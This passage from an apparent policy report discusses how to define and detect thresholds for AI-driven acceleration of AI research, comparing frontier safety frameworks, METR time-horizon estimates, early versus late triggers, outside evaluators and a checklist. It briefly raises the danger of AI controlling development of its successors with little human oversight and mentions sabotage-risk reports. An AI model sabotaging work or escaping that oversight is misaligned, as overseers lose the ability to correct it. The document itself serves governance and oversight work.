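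The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar pair of levels. One was for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The other was for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The three companies used different baselines. Anthropic's was 2018 to 2024, Google DeepMind's was 2020 to 2024, and OpenAI's was 2024 alone. If progress was faster in 2024 than in the years before it, doubling Anthropic's baseline rate requires less of a speedup than doubling OpenAI's.

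### Thresholds based on how a company uses AI

All these definitions treat the threshold as a property of a model or a rate of progress. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, began a series on the subject in December 2026 with a proposal by its director for AI security research, Krystal Jackson. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

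Burtsev's analysis gives a good theoretical reason to look at configurations. In it, two companies with the same model can be on opposite sides of the feedback threshold because one turns more of the AI's work into improvements. *Iron Makes Iron* gives a political reason. It argues that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice, and that rules should focus on the narrower danger of letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight.

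A rule of this kind might require a person to approve the design of every large training run. An auditor could check that from records, without having to measure AI capability. But the rule would not show how fast AI was progressing, since a company could double its pace while a person still approved every design. Approval could also become a formality if reviewers no longer understood the designs, so the auditor would need to know how often they rejected or changed one.

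### Early and vague, or late and precise

The entry-level researcher test is vague and would trigger early. OpenAI's test, a fivefold speedup sustained for months, is somewhat more precise but would trigger late. A late trigger avoids false alarms but may leave no time to act, and a vague one makes it easy for a company under commercial pressure to decide that it hasn't been met.

*OpenAI's red line* proposes a precise and fairly early stopping point, when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months (about 330 working hours), as judged by an independent body. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and if the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will pass 330 hours in about October 2027. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the date anywhere from December 2026 to April 2028. METR also warned in May that its tasks were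 unreliable beyond 16 hours, and the proposed threshold is about 20 times that. Without many more very long tasks, testers could not apply this exact number much more precisely than a vague description.

Anthropic had a similar problem with safety margins. An early version of its policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model's effective compute grew by another factor of six. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques were not good enough to predict with confidence what would happen within the buffer. It also lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six.

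At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, effective compute grows sixfold in about six months. If the pace doubles, that takes about three months. A margin set in effective compute therefore lasts half as long at the point the threshold is meant to detect, and a company that tests every six months could use up the whole margin between two tests.

It is better to use both kinds of trigger, for different responses. An early, vague trigger should set off measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as more frequent testing and access for outside reviewers. A later, better-measured trigger can justify more disruptive measures, such as stopping a training run. Anthropic did something like this when it could no longer easily rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold. It committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more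 capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of arguing about whether each new model had crossed the threshold.

### A checklist, applied to a doubling of pace

A usable threshold needs six things. The table applies them to Anthropic's idea of two years of progress in one, using its internal index.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AECI points gained over 12 months by the company's best model, released or not |
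| Baseline | About 14 points a year, the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Value | 28 points for costly measures, and a lower figure for cheap ones |
| Data | Scores for every leading model, with the tests and the fitting method fixed in advance |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator who sees the unredacted evidence and publishes the verdict |
| Margin for delay | Time to detect the change plus time to install the safeguards |

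The example leaves out whether AI caused the speed-up, because the company's stated worry is that models will improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. That worry applies equally if the extra speed comes from hiring more people. Leaving out the cause also removes the 80 percent estimate, whose basis the public can't see. The cause still matters for deciding whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

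OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that company policies could eventually need to become widely mandated standards, involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). The case for involving outsiders is strongest where a company would lose money by declaring its own threshold crossed. An outside evaluator still needs the company's data, though, and METR needed Anthropic's permission both to see the evidence and to publish it.

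The lower figure depends on how much delay it has to allow for. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, so suppose detection takes three months and new safeguards take another six. If the pace rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 times the baseline over a year, the evaluator has to warn the company nine months before the pace reaches twice the baseline, when it is about 1.6 times the baseline, or 23 points a year. If the pace instead doubles suddenly, no lower figure gives any warning, and the company would need an earlier sign, such as the share of research tasks its AI can do.

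The evaluator also needs a rule for uncertain results. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate is about 27 points a year, clearly above the lower figure and one point short of the higher one. Its confidence interval implies very roughly a 40 percent chance that the true pace had at least doubled. If missing a real crossing would do three times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluator should act whenever the chance of a crossing is above 25 percent. METR's finding would have triggered the more burdensome measures in October under that rule, but only the less burdensome ones under a rule that required a crossing to be more likely than not.
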